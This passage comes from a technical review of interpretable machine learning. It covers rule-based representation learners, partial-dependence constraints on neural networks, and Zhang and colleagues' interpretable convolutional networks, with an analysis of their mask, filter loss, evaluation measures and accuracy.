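The argument for simple models is strongest for tables, because a short rule about age and past strokes already means something to a doctor. Rudin and colleagues contrast tables with raw data, where a single pixel, bit or word is not useful on its own. A short rule about pixels or single words explains little because the same pixel shows a different part of the object if the camera moves slightly, and "good" means the opposite after "not".

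Raw data also weaken the assumption that some simple model always comes close to a complex one. Semenova and colleagues list a known result about functions that take one constant value in each cell of a fixed grid, much like a set of rules that divides up the input. With $N$ cells and $d$ inputs, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/d}$, so halving it takes $2^d$ times as many cells. That is 1,024 times as many for ten columns, and about $10^{236}$ times as many for a small image of 784 pixels. The guarantee covers a very broad family of functions, and real images are far more regular than that. But a model has to compute more useful features from the pixels before it can exploit this regularity, which is why neural networks do better on raw data.

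For images, Rudin and colleagues therefore look for networks whose intermediate steps a person can inspect visually, rather than for short rules over the inputs. They say that several such networks lose no accuracy, but this has to be checked for each design.

### Learning features and rules together

A model can also learn new features that are themselves rules. *Scalable Rule-Based Representation Learning for Interpretable Classification* (2021) introduced the Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL), and *Learning Interpretable Rules for Scalable Data Representation and Classification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends it.

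RRL starts by turning every number into yes-or-no features. For each numerical column, it draws 5, 10 or 50 lower limits and as many upper limits at random, then records which limits each value satisfies. The limits stay fixed during training, while RRL learns which ones to use in its rules.

The next one to four layers are logical. Each has "and" nodes, which are on if all their inputs are on, and "or" nodes, which are on if at least one input is. A connection is either present or absent, so a person can write out each node as a rule. Having both kinds of node keeps some rules short. For example, a rule that joins ten pairs, "(a or b) and (c or d) and ...", contains 20 conditions. The same rule has 1,024 alternatives of ten conditions each if it is written as a list of alternatives that use only "and" inside them.

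The last layer is linear. It gives each rule a weight for every class, then adds up the weights of all the rules that apply, whereas a falling rule list uses only the first rule that applies.

Such a model is hard to train by gradient descent, which makes small changes to the weights in whichever direction lowers the loss. If a connection can only be present or absent, there are no small changes to make. Wang and colleagues therefore store a number between 0 and 1 for each connection and treat the connection as present if the number is above 0.5. They also compute a soft version of the model that uses the stored numbers directly. A standard soft version of "and" is

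$$\prod_j \bigl(1 - w_j(1 - h_j)\bigr),$$

where $h_j$ is an input and $w_j$ is the stored number for its connection. If $w_j = 0$ the input has no effect, and if $w_j = 1$ an input of 0 turns the node off. But with hundreds of inputs the product becomes tiny, and so do the gradients. For instance, 500 factors of 0.98 give 0.00004. Wang and colleagues replace the product with functions that behave in nearly the same way at 0 and 1 but approach zero more slowly.

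Their training method, gradient grafting, combines the two versions. If $u$ is the output of the strict model, $\hat{u}$ the output of the soft one and $\eta$ the step size, each step changes the stored numbers $W$ as follows:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta \, \frac{\partial L(u)}{\partial u} \cdot \frac{\partial \hat{u}}{\partial W}.$$

The first derivative measures how the strict model's loss depends on its output, and the second measures how the soft model's output depends on the stored numbers. Training therefore reduces the errors of the strict model, which is the one people will read, and uses the soft model only to find the direction in which to adjust the stored numbers.

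In an example from Wang and colleagues, an "and" node has inputs 1, 0 and 1, with stored numbers 0.6, 0.1 and 0.7. The strict node keeps only the connections with numbers above 0.5, here the first and third, so its output is 1, while the soft output is 0.994. A small increase in the 0.1 lowers the soft output a little, because the second input is 0, but doesn't change the strict rule. If many training steps raise that number above 0.5, the second input becomes a condition of the rule. In deeper models the gap between the two versions would grow from layer to layer, so each soft layer takes its inputs from the strict layer before it. Without this correction, models with four logical layers did not train well.

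### Accuracy and length of the learned rules

Wang and colleagues tested RRL on 14 datasets of 178 to 102,944 examples each. They report F1 averaged over the classes. F1 falls when a model raises false alarms or misses cases, and its maximum here is 100. CORELS, one of the methods in this selection, searches for the best possible rule list.

| Dataset | Examples | RRL | CORELS | CART | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
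|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 606 | 84.7 | 81.2 | 81.0 | 83.8 | 84.7 |
| Income | 32,561 | 80.4 | 70.6 | 77.1 | 78.4 | 80.6 |
| Bank marketing | 45,211 | 77.2 | 66.9 | 71.4 | 69.8 | 74.7 |
| Chess endgames | 28,056 | 89.7 | 24.9 | 79.2 | 33.1 | 90.0 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 958 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 94.2 | 98.1 | 99.9 |
| Clothing images | 70,000 | 89.6 | 38.1 | 79.6 | 84.5 | 89.8 |

RRL scored higher than XGBoost on eight of the 14 datasets and lower on the other six, never by more than half a point. Wang and colleagues do not claim RRL is significantly more accurate. The cap they put on the number of lists CORELS could examine may have lowered its scores.

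Simple models do not always come close to opaque ones on tabular data. On the chess endgame data, logistic regression scores 33 and XGBoost scores 90. The rules of chess determine the outcome of an endgame, so the data contain no noise, and under the noise explanation we should expect few good models. Tic-tac-toe has no noise either, but a rule list scores 99 there, probably because the correct answer can be stated briefly, since there are only eight ways to get three in a row.

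RRL relies on a penalty on large weights to keep its rules short enough to read, but the penalty doesn't guarantee short rules. With a strong penalty, the model that predicts which patients with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's disease has six rules, each with at most three conditions, and an F1 score of 87. A doctor could check all six rules in a few minutes. One rule applies if a brain scan measure called AV45 is above 1.222 and the volume of the entorhinal cortex is at most 3,874 cubic millimetres. It adds 0.80 to the score for Alzheimer's and subtracts 0.24 from the score for no Alzheimer's.

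A weaker penalty leaves many more rules, most of which have small weights and only slightly adjust the output. Wang and colleagues say that these rules make the model more accurate but less interpretable, and suggest reading the rules with large weights first. This gives a reasonable overview, but many small weights can add up to change a decision. Depth also makes the model harder to read. If a node joins ten rules and each of those joins ten conditions, the reader has to follow a hundred conditions. For a given number of connections, RRL was usually more accurate than the other rule-based models, but its most accurate versions are not necessarily readable.

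The clothing images are a special case because they are small and show each item in a standard position, so a given pixel usually shows the same part of a garment. Even so, Wang and colleagues presented the rules as pictures instead of text. For each class, they merged the ten rules with the largest weights into one picture showing where the rules require light or dark pixels. In these pictures, sleeves distinguish pullovers from T-shirts, and heels distinguish ankle boots from sneakers. Wang and colleagues warn that turning an image into a list of pixels can lose spatial information.

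### Restricting how a network responds to one input

Designers can also leave most of a network opaque and restrict how its output responds to a particular input. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, do this for cases where an expert knows roughly what shape the response should have. Partial dependence is the average output of a model $h$ when one feature, or a small group of features, $x_k$ is set to a chosen value and the others keep the values they have in the data:

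$$PD(x_k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h\bigl(x_k, x_{-k}^{(i)}\bigr).$$

One of their examples predicts the strength of concrete from its age and seven other properties. To find the partial dependence at seven days, they set the age of every sample to seven days and average the predictions. Repeating this for other ages gives a curve. Earlier work suggests that strength grows with the logarithm of age, so the curve should look like $\phi_0 \ln(\text{age}) + \phi_1$. Training minimises

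$$(1-\lambda) \times \text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{distance from the expected curve},$$

and from time to time it adjusts $\phi_0$ and $\phi_1$ to fit the network. The expert supplies only the general shape.

The penalty lowered the prediction error with 25 or 50 training samples, but with 100 the unrestricted network did as well. The penalty helped most beyond the range of the training data. Claes and colleagues trained networks only on concrete up to 15 days old, then tested them on older samples. Applying the penalty at evenly spaced ages, including ages absent from the training data, made the error far lower than without it, but applying it only at the ages in the training data helped little and sometimes made the results worse. They found the same pattern when predicting the acidity of lakes and rivers from their alkalinity.

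These results show that a restriction people can understand may improve accuracy, at least when data are scarce and the expert is roughly right. But the penalty is a soft constraint on one curve, and the rest of the network remains as hard to read as before. The partial dependence curve shows a feature's whole effect, apart from a constant, in a model that adds up one curve per feature, but only an average effect in other networks. If ageing strengthened half of the mixtures and weakened the other half equally, the curve would be flat, and a reader would wrongly conclude that age made no difference.

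## How does an interpretable convolutional network tie a filter to an object part?

Short rules about pixels explain little, so a readable image classifier first needs features that mean something to people. Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2018), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, tried to get such features from the filters in a network's last convolutional layers. In an ordinary network, one of these filters may respond to both the head and the legs of a cat, so its feature map doesn't show which part the network has found. The researchers wanted to train each filter to respond to a single part of a single kind of object, without using part labels.

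One motive was that an accurate network can rely on the wrong features. Zhang and colleagues mention a network that used people's eyes to decide whether they were wearing lipstick. Filters with clear meanings could also help people find the cause of a failure. Zhang's slide set *Deep Visual Models with Interpretable Features and Modularized Structures* describes an imaginary inquiry into a traffic accident. The car's computer lists what each filter detected, and a person notices that a filter for roads had responded to a river.

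### Converting an existing network

Zhang and colleagues started from four standard networks, AlexNet and three versions of VGG. They changed every filter in the last convolutional layer and added a second layer of changed filters on top. The earlier layers began with weights from training on 1.2 million photographs, while the new layer and the fully connected layers began from scratch. Further training on pictures of animals could then adjust all the weights. They left out residual networks because shortcuts between layers in those networks mix the patterns of several filters in one feature map.

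Each changed filter has its own mask and loss. The network applies the mask whenever it processes a picture, but uses the loss only during training.

### The mask

The mask works in four steps:

1. The filter produces its feature map $x$, an $n \times n$ grid, and the network replaces negative values with zero.
2. The network finds the unit with the highest value and treats its position, $\hat{\mu}$, as the position of the part.
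3. From $n^2$ fixed templates, one for each position in the grid, it takes the one centred on $\hat{\mu}$.
4. It multiplies the map by the template cell by cell and again replaces negative values with zero.

The template for position $\mu$ has the value

$$t_{ij} = \tau \cdot \max\left(1 - \beta\,\frac{\lVert [i,j]-\mu \rVert_1}{n},\; -1\right)$$

in row $i$ and column $j$. The L1 distance $\lVert [i,j]-\mu \rVert_1$ is the number of horizontal and vertical steps from that cell to the centre. The constant $\beta$ sets how quickly the values fall, and Zhang and colleagues used $\beta = 4$. The constant $\tau$ is $0.5/n^2$ and scales the whole template.

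The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 produces maps of 14 by 14, or 196 units. With $n = 14$ and $\beta = 4$, the value falls by 2/7 of $\tau$ with each step. For a peak near the middle of the map, the template looks like this:

| Steps from the peak | Units | Template value, divided by $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 16 | −0.14 |
| 5 | 20 | −0.43 |
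| 6 | 24 | −0.71 |
| 7 or more | 111 | −1 |

Suppose a filter has a value of 9 at a cat's head, 7 at a unit two steps away and 6 at a paw six steps from the head. Ignoring $\tau$, which shrinks every value by the same factor, the mask keeps the 9 and reduces the 7 to 3. It turns the 6 into about −4.3, which is then set to zero, so later layers receive the filter's response to the head but not to the paw.

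The mask keeps only the units within three steps of the peak, at most $1 + 4 + 8 + 12 = 25$ of the 196. The limit falls to 16 if the peak is on an edge of the map and to 10 if it is in a corner. These limits hold even for a filter with random weights, because the network applies the mask regardless of what the filter has learned.

The constraint limits each filter to one place per picture, but not to the same part in every picture. If a filter's highest value is at the head in one photograph and at the paw in the next, the mask keeps the head in the first and the paw in the second. The mask also doesn't turn a filter off when its part is missing. A network in use isn't given the picture's category, so it centres a template on the highest value even if the picture contains no cat. The 25 units are 13% of the map but may depend on much more than 13% of the picture, since each unit in a late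 layer depends on a large patch of it.

### The filter loss

The filter loss is meant to tie each filter to a part. It uses the same $n^2$ templates and adds a negative template $T^-$, in which every cell is $-\tau$, for pictures that do not contain the part. A 14 by 14 map therefore has 197 templates. To measure how well a map fits a template, Zhang and colleagues multiply the two cell by cell, add up the products and convert the sum into a probability:

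$$p(x|T) = \frac{1}{Z_T}\exp\Bigl(\sum_{ij} x_{ij}\,t_{ij}\Bigr).$$

The number $Z_T$ makes the probabilities of all the training maps add up to one for each template.

If a map has a single active unit with a value of 1,000, the sum for the template centred on that unit is 2.55, since $\tau$ is about 0.00255. If the same activity is split between two units of 500 each, at least seven steps apart, the two products cancel for a template centred on either unit, and the sum is 0. The concentrated map therefore fits its template about 13 times as well, because $e^{2.55} \approx 12.8$. For the negative template, the best possible sum is 0, which only a map with no active units reaches.

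If the values were 10 and 5 instead of 1,000 and 500, the concentrated map would fit only about 3% better. Weak maps therefore all fit the templates about equally well, and a filter can lower its loss just by responding more strongly. This probably explains why, in one version of VGG-16, filters trained with the loss had an average peak of 949 on their own category, compared with 41 for filters trained without it.

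The loss for a filter is minus the mutual information between its maps $X$ and the templates $\mathbf{T}$:

$$\text{Loss}_f = \sum_{x}\sum_{T} p(x|T)\,p(T)\,\bigl[\log p(x) - \log p(x|T)\bigr].$$

Here $p(x)$ is the average of $p(x|T)$ over all the templates, weighted by their prior probabilities. Mutual information is high when a map leaves little doubt about which template it matches. The prior probabilities $p(T)$ are fixed at $\alpha/n^2$ for each positive template and $1-\alpha$ for the negative one, where $\alpha = n^2/(1+n^2)$. This makes all 197 templates equally likely, so the part's absence has the same prior probability as its presence at any single position, even though most of the images a cat filter processes will contain no cat if it is trained on six kinds of animal.

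### Whether the part is present, and where

Zhang and colleagues rewrite the loss to show what it rewards. Let $\mathbf{T}^+$ be the set of all positive templates, and let $\mathbf{T}'$ be the simple choice between $\mathbf{T}^+$ and $T^-$, in other words between "present" and "absent". Then

$$\text{Loss}_f = -H(\mathbf{T}) + H(\mathbf{T}'|X) + \sum_x p(\mathbf{T}^+,x)\,H(\mathbf{T}^+|X=x).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 1 bit for a choice between two equally likely options and about 7.6 bits for 196. The first term depends only on the fixed priors, so training cannot change it.

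The second term is the inter-category entropy, the uncertainty about whether the part is present. It is low if each map is either clearly active or clearly inactive. A map contributes 1 bit if it leaves a 50% chance that the part is present, and 0.47 bits if the chance is 90% or 10%.

The third term is the spatial entropy, the uncertainty about where the part is, given that it is present. It is low if the map has a single peak. If a filter responds equally to a cat's head and its legs, the map has a spatial entropy of about 1 bit. The loss weights this entropy by the probability that the part is present, so if that probability is 0.9, the map contributes $0.47 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.37$ bits.

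Neither term compares the peak in one picture with the peak in another, so the loss only indirectly pushes a filter towards a consistent part. A filter applies the same weights everywhere, so one that responds to both heads and paws will usually respond to both when a picture contains both, and the spatial term will penalise the result. But a filter could respond to heads when they are visible and to paws when the head is hidden, and each map would still have one clean peak and a low loss. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) say in *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, the longer journal version of the work, that the single peak "ensures" that a filter represents a specific part, but the formula supports only the weaker claim that it makes this more likely.

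### How a filter gets its category

The entropy terms don't use category labels, so a filter that was clearly active for half the cats and half the dogs, and inactive for the rest, could satisfy both terms. The training program uses the labels when it assigns each filter to a category. It adds up the values in the filter's map for each picture, averages these totals over each category's pictures, and picks the category with the highest average.

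Each map also gets a target template $\hat{T}$. For a picture from the filter's own category, this is the template centred on the map's peak. For any other picture, it is the negative template. Zhang and colleagues found that, after the early stages of training, the target template fits far better than the others, so they keep only its contribution to the gradient. In compact form, this is

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{Loss}_f}{\partial x_{ij}} \approx -\,p(\hat{T})\;\hat{t}_{ij}\;p(x|\hat{T})\,\log\frac{p(x|\hat{T})}{p(x)}.$$

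(The published formulas for this gradient and for the spatial entropy both lack a minus sign, though the derivations need it.)

The logarithm is positive if the map fits its target better than it fits the templates on average. In that case, a training update on a cat picture raises a cat filter's values within three steps of the peak and lowers them everywhere else. An update on a dog picture lowers the whole map. If the map fits its target worse than average, these directions reverse. The loss therefore seems to strengthen a filter's existing preference rather than create one. A filter that initially responds slightly more to cats than to dogs becomes a cat filter, and training then suppresses its response to dogs.

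Zhang writes the total loss as the task loss, which penalizes wrong classifications, plus the sum of all the filter losses. In practice, each map receives a gradient from both, and the filter loss has a weight $\lambda$. In the $t$-th pass through the training data, $\lambda$ is proportional to the filter's average peak divided by $t$. If the peaks stayed the same, the weight in the tenth pass would be a tenth of its first value. So the filter loss pushes filters towards single parts most strongly early in training, when they are still forming. Both gradients also flow back into the earlier layers, which learn to produce the features that the changed filters use.

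### What training leaves free

The method restricts only the last two convolutional layers, so filters in earlier layers can still respond to mixtures of unrelated patterns. Someone may also know that a filter is active at the head but not whether it detects the outline of the ears or the texture of the fur.

The fully connected layers after the masks are also unrestricted, so how they combine the parts into an output remains opaque. Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in a preprint of *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, suggested using the gradients of the output with respect to the feature maps to divide a score of 0.7 for "bird" into 0.4 from the head, 0.2 from the wing and 0.1 from the feet. This is a post-hoc explanation, although it refers to parts instead of pixels. The shares describe the effect of small changes, so in a network with several non-linear layers, the head's share need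 not match how much the score would change if the head were missing.

Training also determines which part each filter represents. Every filter has its own loss, and no term rewards two filters for representing different parts. If the head is the best clue to the category, many filters may come to represent it and none the tail. Zhang and colleagues report that filters usually represented heads, and attribute this to the network keeping the most distinctive parts and discarding the rest.

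A filter may learn a part that has no name, such as half a head, the head and neck together, or the area where the torso meets the tail. Since the training data contain no part names, a person has to look at many feature maps afterwards and decide what to call each filter. That person can choose a wrong name even if training has worked perfectly. The model is interpretable by construction only in the sense that training pushes each filter toward one compact pattern.

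### The assumption about repeated patterns

The method has no part labels, so it needs another way to tell a part from a texture. Zhang and colleagues assume that a shape which appears in several places on an object is probably a texture, such as a colour or an edge, and that a part appears only once. Eyes appear twice, but they argue that the left and right eyes can have separate filters, because the surroundings of one eye are the mirror image of the other's. A filter can pick out one eye if it also takes in the nose next to it.

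This works less well for parts whose surroundings are alike. A horse seen from the side has four similar legs, and a filter would naturally respond to all of them. The spatial term penalises that filter, and the mask removes its response to any leg more than three steps from the strongest response. The result also depends on scale. If two eyes are three steps apart in the feature map, the mask can keep the responses to both, but in a close-up they may be six steps apart, and the mask then keeps only one.

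The assumption also makes useful textures harder to represent. Stripes are a good way to recognise a zebra, but they cover the whole animal, so a filter's response to them would have no single peak. The filter has to respond to only one striped area or not respond to stripes at all.

The method assumes that each picture contains one object, so a picture with two cats causes the same problem as a horse with four legs. For the main single-animal experiments, Zhang and colleagues used the datasets' bounding boxes to crop each animal out of its photograph. They therefore needed each animal's location, though no labels for its parts.

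The method also assumes that different categories share no parts. Zhang and colleagues defend this by saying that the eyes of dogs and cats appear in different surroundings. Under this assumption, a filter cannot represent eyes in general, so the network has to learn them separately for each animal. Each category also needs its own filters. If 512 filters in a layer are divided evenly, each category gets about 85 with six categories and 17 with thirty. With a thousand categories, about half would get none. Zhang and colleagues accept that having many categories would either reduce accuracy or require a much larger layer.

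### Changes in the journal version

The 2017 preprint promised new filters for textures and for parts that several categories share. The journal version contains neither and lists the method's unsuitability for textures as a drawback. Its changes mostly clarify the original design.

Zhang and colleagues now define the loss through the position of the part instead of through templates. The part can be at any of the $n^2$ positions, or at a "dummy location" if it is absent. A good filter's map shows where the part is, and the templates are only a convenient way to estimate how well a map fits each possible position. The calculation is the same as before, but this definition makes it clearer which choices one could change. With part labels, for example, one could fix a filter's part in advance and take the probability of each position from the labels.

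The journal version also treats the mask as a separate layer above the filters. This made it possible to train networks with the mask but without the filter loss and see how much each contributes.

The parameter $\beta$, previously fixed at 4, now changes during training but stays close to that value. It controls the size of the area that the mask lets through, since a unit passes only if it is fewer than $n/\beta$ steps from the peak. On a 14 by 14 map, $\beta = 2$ would let through up to 85 units and $\beta = 7$ only five. The template is always a diamond, however, so the same shape has to fit both a long tail and a round head.

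### Groups of filters instead of templates

In *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), Shen, Wei and colleagues, including Zhang, object that the 2018 design can represent only parts in ball-like areas. They reason that networks often use several filters together to represent one part. Instead of using templates, their method divides a layer's filters into $K$ groups and trains the filters in each group to respond similarly.

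The similarity of two filters is $s_{ij} = \rho_{ij} + 1$, where $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between their feature maps across the training pictures. It ranges from 0 to 2. The loss is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\text{total similarity within group } k}{\text{total similarity between group } k \text{ and all filters}}.$$

If four filters form two groups of two, with a correlation of 0.8 within each group and 0 between the groups, the similarities within a group total $2 + 2 + 1.8 + 1.8 = 7.6$, including each filter's similarity of 2 to itself. The similarities to the other group add 4, so each fraction is $7.6/11.6 \approx 0.66$ and the loss is about −1.31. If all four filters had a correlation of 0.8 with one another, the fractions would fall to 0.51 and the loss would rise to −1.03. The loss is therefore lower when filters agree within groups and differ between them, whereas the 2018 loss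 did nothing to make filters differ.

The program groups the filters automatically, and the user chooses only the number of groups. For fixed network weights, finding the best grouping is a spectral clustering problem, a standard task of dividing items so that similar ones stay together. The program regroups the filters after each pass through the training data, then resumes adjusting the weights. Shen and colleagues used five groups for most single categories and 16 for a dataset of faces, where they wanted finer detail.

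For several categories, training adds another loss, which compares pictures instead of filters. It rewards each group of filters for responding about as strongly to two pictures of the same category, and differently to two pictures of different categories. This loss replaces the rule that assigns each filter a category, and is more flexible because a group may respond to a few categories rather than exactly one.

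Without templates, a filter can follow the outline of a part or cover an area with no fixed shape, such as the sky behind a bird. A filter for the sky may be easy to understand but still be poor evidence that an image shows a bird. Shen and colleagues also applied this template-free method to residual networks and DenseNets, which both have shortcuts between layers.

Removing the mask also removes the design's only hard constraint, leaving just penalties. The new penalty measures whether filters respond similarly, not whether each has a single peak. If all the filters in a group responded to both the head and the legs of a cat, the loss would still be low as long as the other groups responded to something else.

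## Do the filters of an interpretable convolutional network stand for object parts?

A filter can have a low filter loss and still respond to different parts in different pictures. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues compared trained filters with part labels in three collections of animal pictures. VOC Part has outlines of body parts for six kinds of animal, the ILSVRC Animal-Part dataset has boxes around the heads and legs of thirty kinds, and CUB200-2011 has marked points, such as the tail, on about 11,800 bird photographs. Training did not use these labels.

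### Two measures

Part interpretability measures how well the area that a filter responds to matches a part with a name. For each filter, Zhang and colleagues collect the feature maps for all the test pictures and keep the highest 0.5% of the values. On a 14 by 14 map, that is about one unit per picture on average. They estimate which area of each picture these units depend on, $S_f$, and compare it with the outline of each labelled part, $S_k$. The filter matches the part in that picture if

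$$\frac{|S_f \cap S_k|}{|S_f \cup S_k|} > 0.2,$$

where the top is the area that the two regions share and the bottom is the area that they cover together. A filter's score is the share of pictures in which it matches a part, out of all those that show the part, for whichever part gives the highest share. A filter that matches the head in 80% of cases and the torso in 30% scores 0.8. The network's score is the average over its filters.

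An overlap of 0.2 is a lenient requirement, since two regions of equal size reach it by sharing a third of their area. Bau and colleagues, who devised the measure in 2017, required only 0.04, but they also applied it to colours and textures. In the journal version, Zhang and colleagues say they did not require more because the part a filter represents may have no name, and because methods for estimating the area a unit depends on give only its approximate size.

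Location instability avoids both problems because it uses only the position of the filter's peak, $\hat{\mu}$. If $p_k$ is the position of a landmark, such as the centre of the head, and the picture is $w$ wide and $h$ high, the relative distance between them is

$$d = \frac{\lVert p_k - \hat{\mu} \rVert}{\sqrt{w^2+h^2}}.$$

The location instability is the standard deviation of $d$ across pictures, averaged over landmarks and filters. A filter that always detects the shoulder should peak at about the same distance from the head in each picture, so its instability should be low. For each filter and landmark, the calculation uses only the 100 pictures with the strongest peaks, so it does not cover the filter's weaker responses.

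### Better scores on both measures

Both measures improved. When Zhang and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise each of the six VOC animals, the average part interpretability of VGG-16 rose from 0.495 to 0.770. VGG-S improved least, from 0.257 to 0.390, and its score for sheep fell slightly. When they trained one VGG-16 network to distinguish all six animals, the score rose from 0.723 to 0.897.

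On the ILSVRC animals, the location instability of VGG-16 fell from 0.144 to 0.085, and it fell for all thirty animals. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, the standard deviation of the distance therefore fell from about 46 pixels to about 27. One cell of the feature map corresponds to 16 pixels, so the typical variation fell from almost three cells to fewer than two.

### How much the mask contributes

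Zhang and colleagues scored each interpretable filter on its feature map after applying the mask, which removes any response more than three steps from the peak. This can raise part interpretability even if the filter has learned nothing new. Suppose a cat's head covers 100 small squares of a picture. A filter's region covers 40 of these squares, another 20 beside the head and 100 around the paws. The overlap with the head is $40/(100+160-40) \approx 0.18$, so the filter does not match. If the mask removes the response at the paws, the overlap becomes $40/(100+60-40) \approx 0.33$ and the filter matches.

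Some of the rise from 0.495 to 0.770 may therefore come directly from the mask. Testing a network with the mask but without the filter loss would help show how much, but neither the 2018 paper nor the journal version gives the part interpretability of such a network.

Location instability looks like the cleaner measure. The mask multiplies the peak by the largest number in the template, so it cannot move the peak to another place. But the journal version adds two comparisons that make the result harder to interpret. One is an ordinary network with an extra layer, which is as deep as the interpretable network. The other, for the VOC animals only, has the mask but not the filter loss. These are the results for the top convolutional layer of VGG-16:

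| Network | ILSVRC animals | VOC animals | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.144 | 0.139 | 0.137 |
| Ordinary, with an extra layer | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.097 |
| Mask without filter loss | – | 0.094 | – |
| Mask and filter loss | 0.085 | 0.096 | 0.076 |

The extra layer alone accounts for about 40% of the improvement on the ILSVRC animals and two thirds of it on the birds. On the VOC animals, the mask lowers the instability much further, but adding the filter loss does not lower it any more. The other three networks follow the same pattern, and their instability differs by at most 0.002 with and without the loss.

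This is probably because the method changes two consecutive layers. The masks in the lower layer reduce each map to one small area before the top layer receives it. The top layer's filters are therefore likely to peak where many of the lower filters do, regardless of what the top layer's filters have learned.

The lower of the two changed layers gives a better test of the loss, because no mask comes before it. On the VOC animals, its instability was 0.139 in the ordinary network, 0.134 with the mask and 0.126 with both the mask and the loss. On the ILSVRC animals, the figures were 0.142, 0.136 and 0.118. So the loss makes the peaks steadier, and has a larger effect here than the mask. But the whole method lowers this layer's instability by only 9% on the VOC animals and 17% on the ILSVRC animals, compared with 41% in the top layer on the ILSVRC animals.

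The loss has a clearer effect on how concentrated the responses are. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of a filter's total response, before masking, that lies in the area the mask would keep. In VGG-16 networks for the VOC animals, the share was 57% with the loss and 37% without it. Since the loss trains filters to concentrate their responses, the higher share confirms that training works, but it does not show that the filters detect parts. Even with the loss, 43% of the response lay outside the area, so these networks rely on the mask to give each filter a single location.

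The loss also made filters more selective for their own categories. In one VGG-16 network, the average peak was about 12 times as high on a filter's own category as on the others, compared with three times without the loss. Zhang and colleagues also used single filters to separate birds from random pictures by checking whether the filter's peak exceeded a threshold. With the best threshold for each filter, the average accuracy was 82.4% for the interpretable VGG-16's filters and 72.1% for the ordinary one's.

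### From a steady location to a meaning

Even a filter with a steady peak may not detect a part. Zhang and colleagues cropped the pictures around each animal, so the head and torso often appear in similar places. A filter that always peaked near the centre of the picture might therefore have a fairly low instability. They do not report the instability of a fixed point in every picture, which would show how low. The measure can also be too strict. As they point out, the distance between a snake's head and tail changes whenever the snake moves, so a filter that detected the tail perfectly would still seem unstable.

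The filters also represented heads less consistently than the summary by Zhang and colleagues suggests. When the researchers named filters by hand, they labelled 75% of those in the horse network and 52% of those in the sheep network as torso filters. The share was between 33% and 39% for birds, cows and dogs, and 4% for cats. All the percentages in this count are multiples of 1/52, which suggests that they named 52 filters per network, although each layer has at least 256. If three quarters of a network's filters represent the torso, a reader learns little about how the network recognises a horse from seeing that one of them is active.

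Zhang and colleagues also used the names to examine errors. In pictures that a network had wrongly classified as containing its target animal, they marked the areas where filters had falsely detected parts. This could help a developer see why the network failed, but they did not test whether people could use the names to predict or correct its errors.

### Accuracy

The effect on accuracy depended on the task. Zhang and colleagues report these results for VGG-16:

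| Task | Ordinary | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise one ILSVRC animal | 98.58% | 96.67% |
| Recognise one VOC animal | 98.66% | 95.39% |
| Recognise birds | 98.91% | 96.51% |
| Choose between six VOC animals | 89.71% | 91.60% |

On the birds, the interpretable network made more than three times as many mistakes as the ordinary one, with an error rate of 3.49% compared with 1.09%. The losses in the first three rows look small because the ordinary networks were so accurate. Networks with the mask but without the filter loss were also less accurate than ordinary ones, which suggests that discarding most of each feature map itself lowers accuracy.

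When the networks classified six animal categories, accuracy rose, especially for VGG-S, from 78.15% to 86.13%. The filter loss may have helped by separating the categories before the final layers. But the interpretable networks also had an extra layer, and the accuracy results do not include an ordinary network of the same depth, so the gain may have little to do with interpretability.

Zhang and colleagues also report higher accuracy on all thirty ILSVRC animals, for example 97.99% for the interpretable version of VGG-M and 96.73% for the ordinary one. These figures average thirty yes-or-no answers per picture. A network that always answered "no" would be right 29 times out of 30, or 96.67%, so the ordinary VGG-M beats it by only 0.06 percentage points. Despite the higher accuracy they report, Zhang and colleagues predict in their closing discussion that accuracy will fall slightly when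 there are many categories.

The interpretable networks were also somewhat easier to fool. In the journal version, Zhang and colleagues made small, deliberate changes to pictures of birds until the networks misclassified them. The changes needed were 4% to 20% smaller for the interpretable networks, which the researchers attribute to these networks ignoring textures.

### Removing filters to test the decision

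None of these measures shows whether a network's decision depends on a particular filter. Removing the filter and seeing what changes is a more direct test. Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) did this in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* for a related design that ties each filter to a category instead of a part. They used residual networks, which Zhang and colleagues had left out.

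Their method learns a gate between 0 and 1 for every pair of filter and category. In some passes through the training data, the network multiplies each feature map by its gate for the picture's true category and has to classify the picture from the result. A penalty on the sum of the gates closes most of them, but every filter keeps at least one gate fully open. In the other passes the network trains normally, and the finished network does not use the gates. Training therefore encourages each filter to respond to only a few categories but does not force it to.

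Liang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. The gated network was 91.9% accurate, compared with 91.7% for an ordinary one. After they removed the filters whose gate for "plane" was above 0.5, the gated network could no longer recognise planes. The ordinary network still recognised planes after they removed the 10% of its filters that responded most strongly to them. This is causal evidence that the gated network needs its "plane" filters to recognise planes, but it doesn't show what those filters detect, which might be wings or just blue sky.

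*PICNN* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the gates with probabilities. For each picture, the method randomly draws a group of filters using the probabilities for one category, and trains the network to classify the picture both from all its filters and from this group alone. When the true category was used to choose the group, which filters were active revealed the answer, and the loss for the group quickly fell to zero. The method therefore draws the category at random from the probabilities the network predicts using all its filters.

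The paper compared its method with two earlier ones on CIFAR-10, using the same type of residual network for each. The last column measures how much a filter's response reveals about whether a picture belongs to the filter's best-matching category.

| Network | Accuracy with all filters | With only one category's group | Without that group | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 58.8% | 95.0% | 0.191 |
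| Shen and colleagues | 95.5% | – | – | 0.067 |
| Liang and colleagues | 83.0% | 50.5% | 65.9% | 0.132 |
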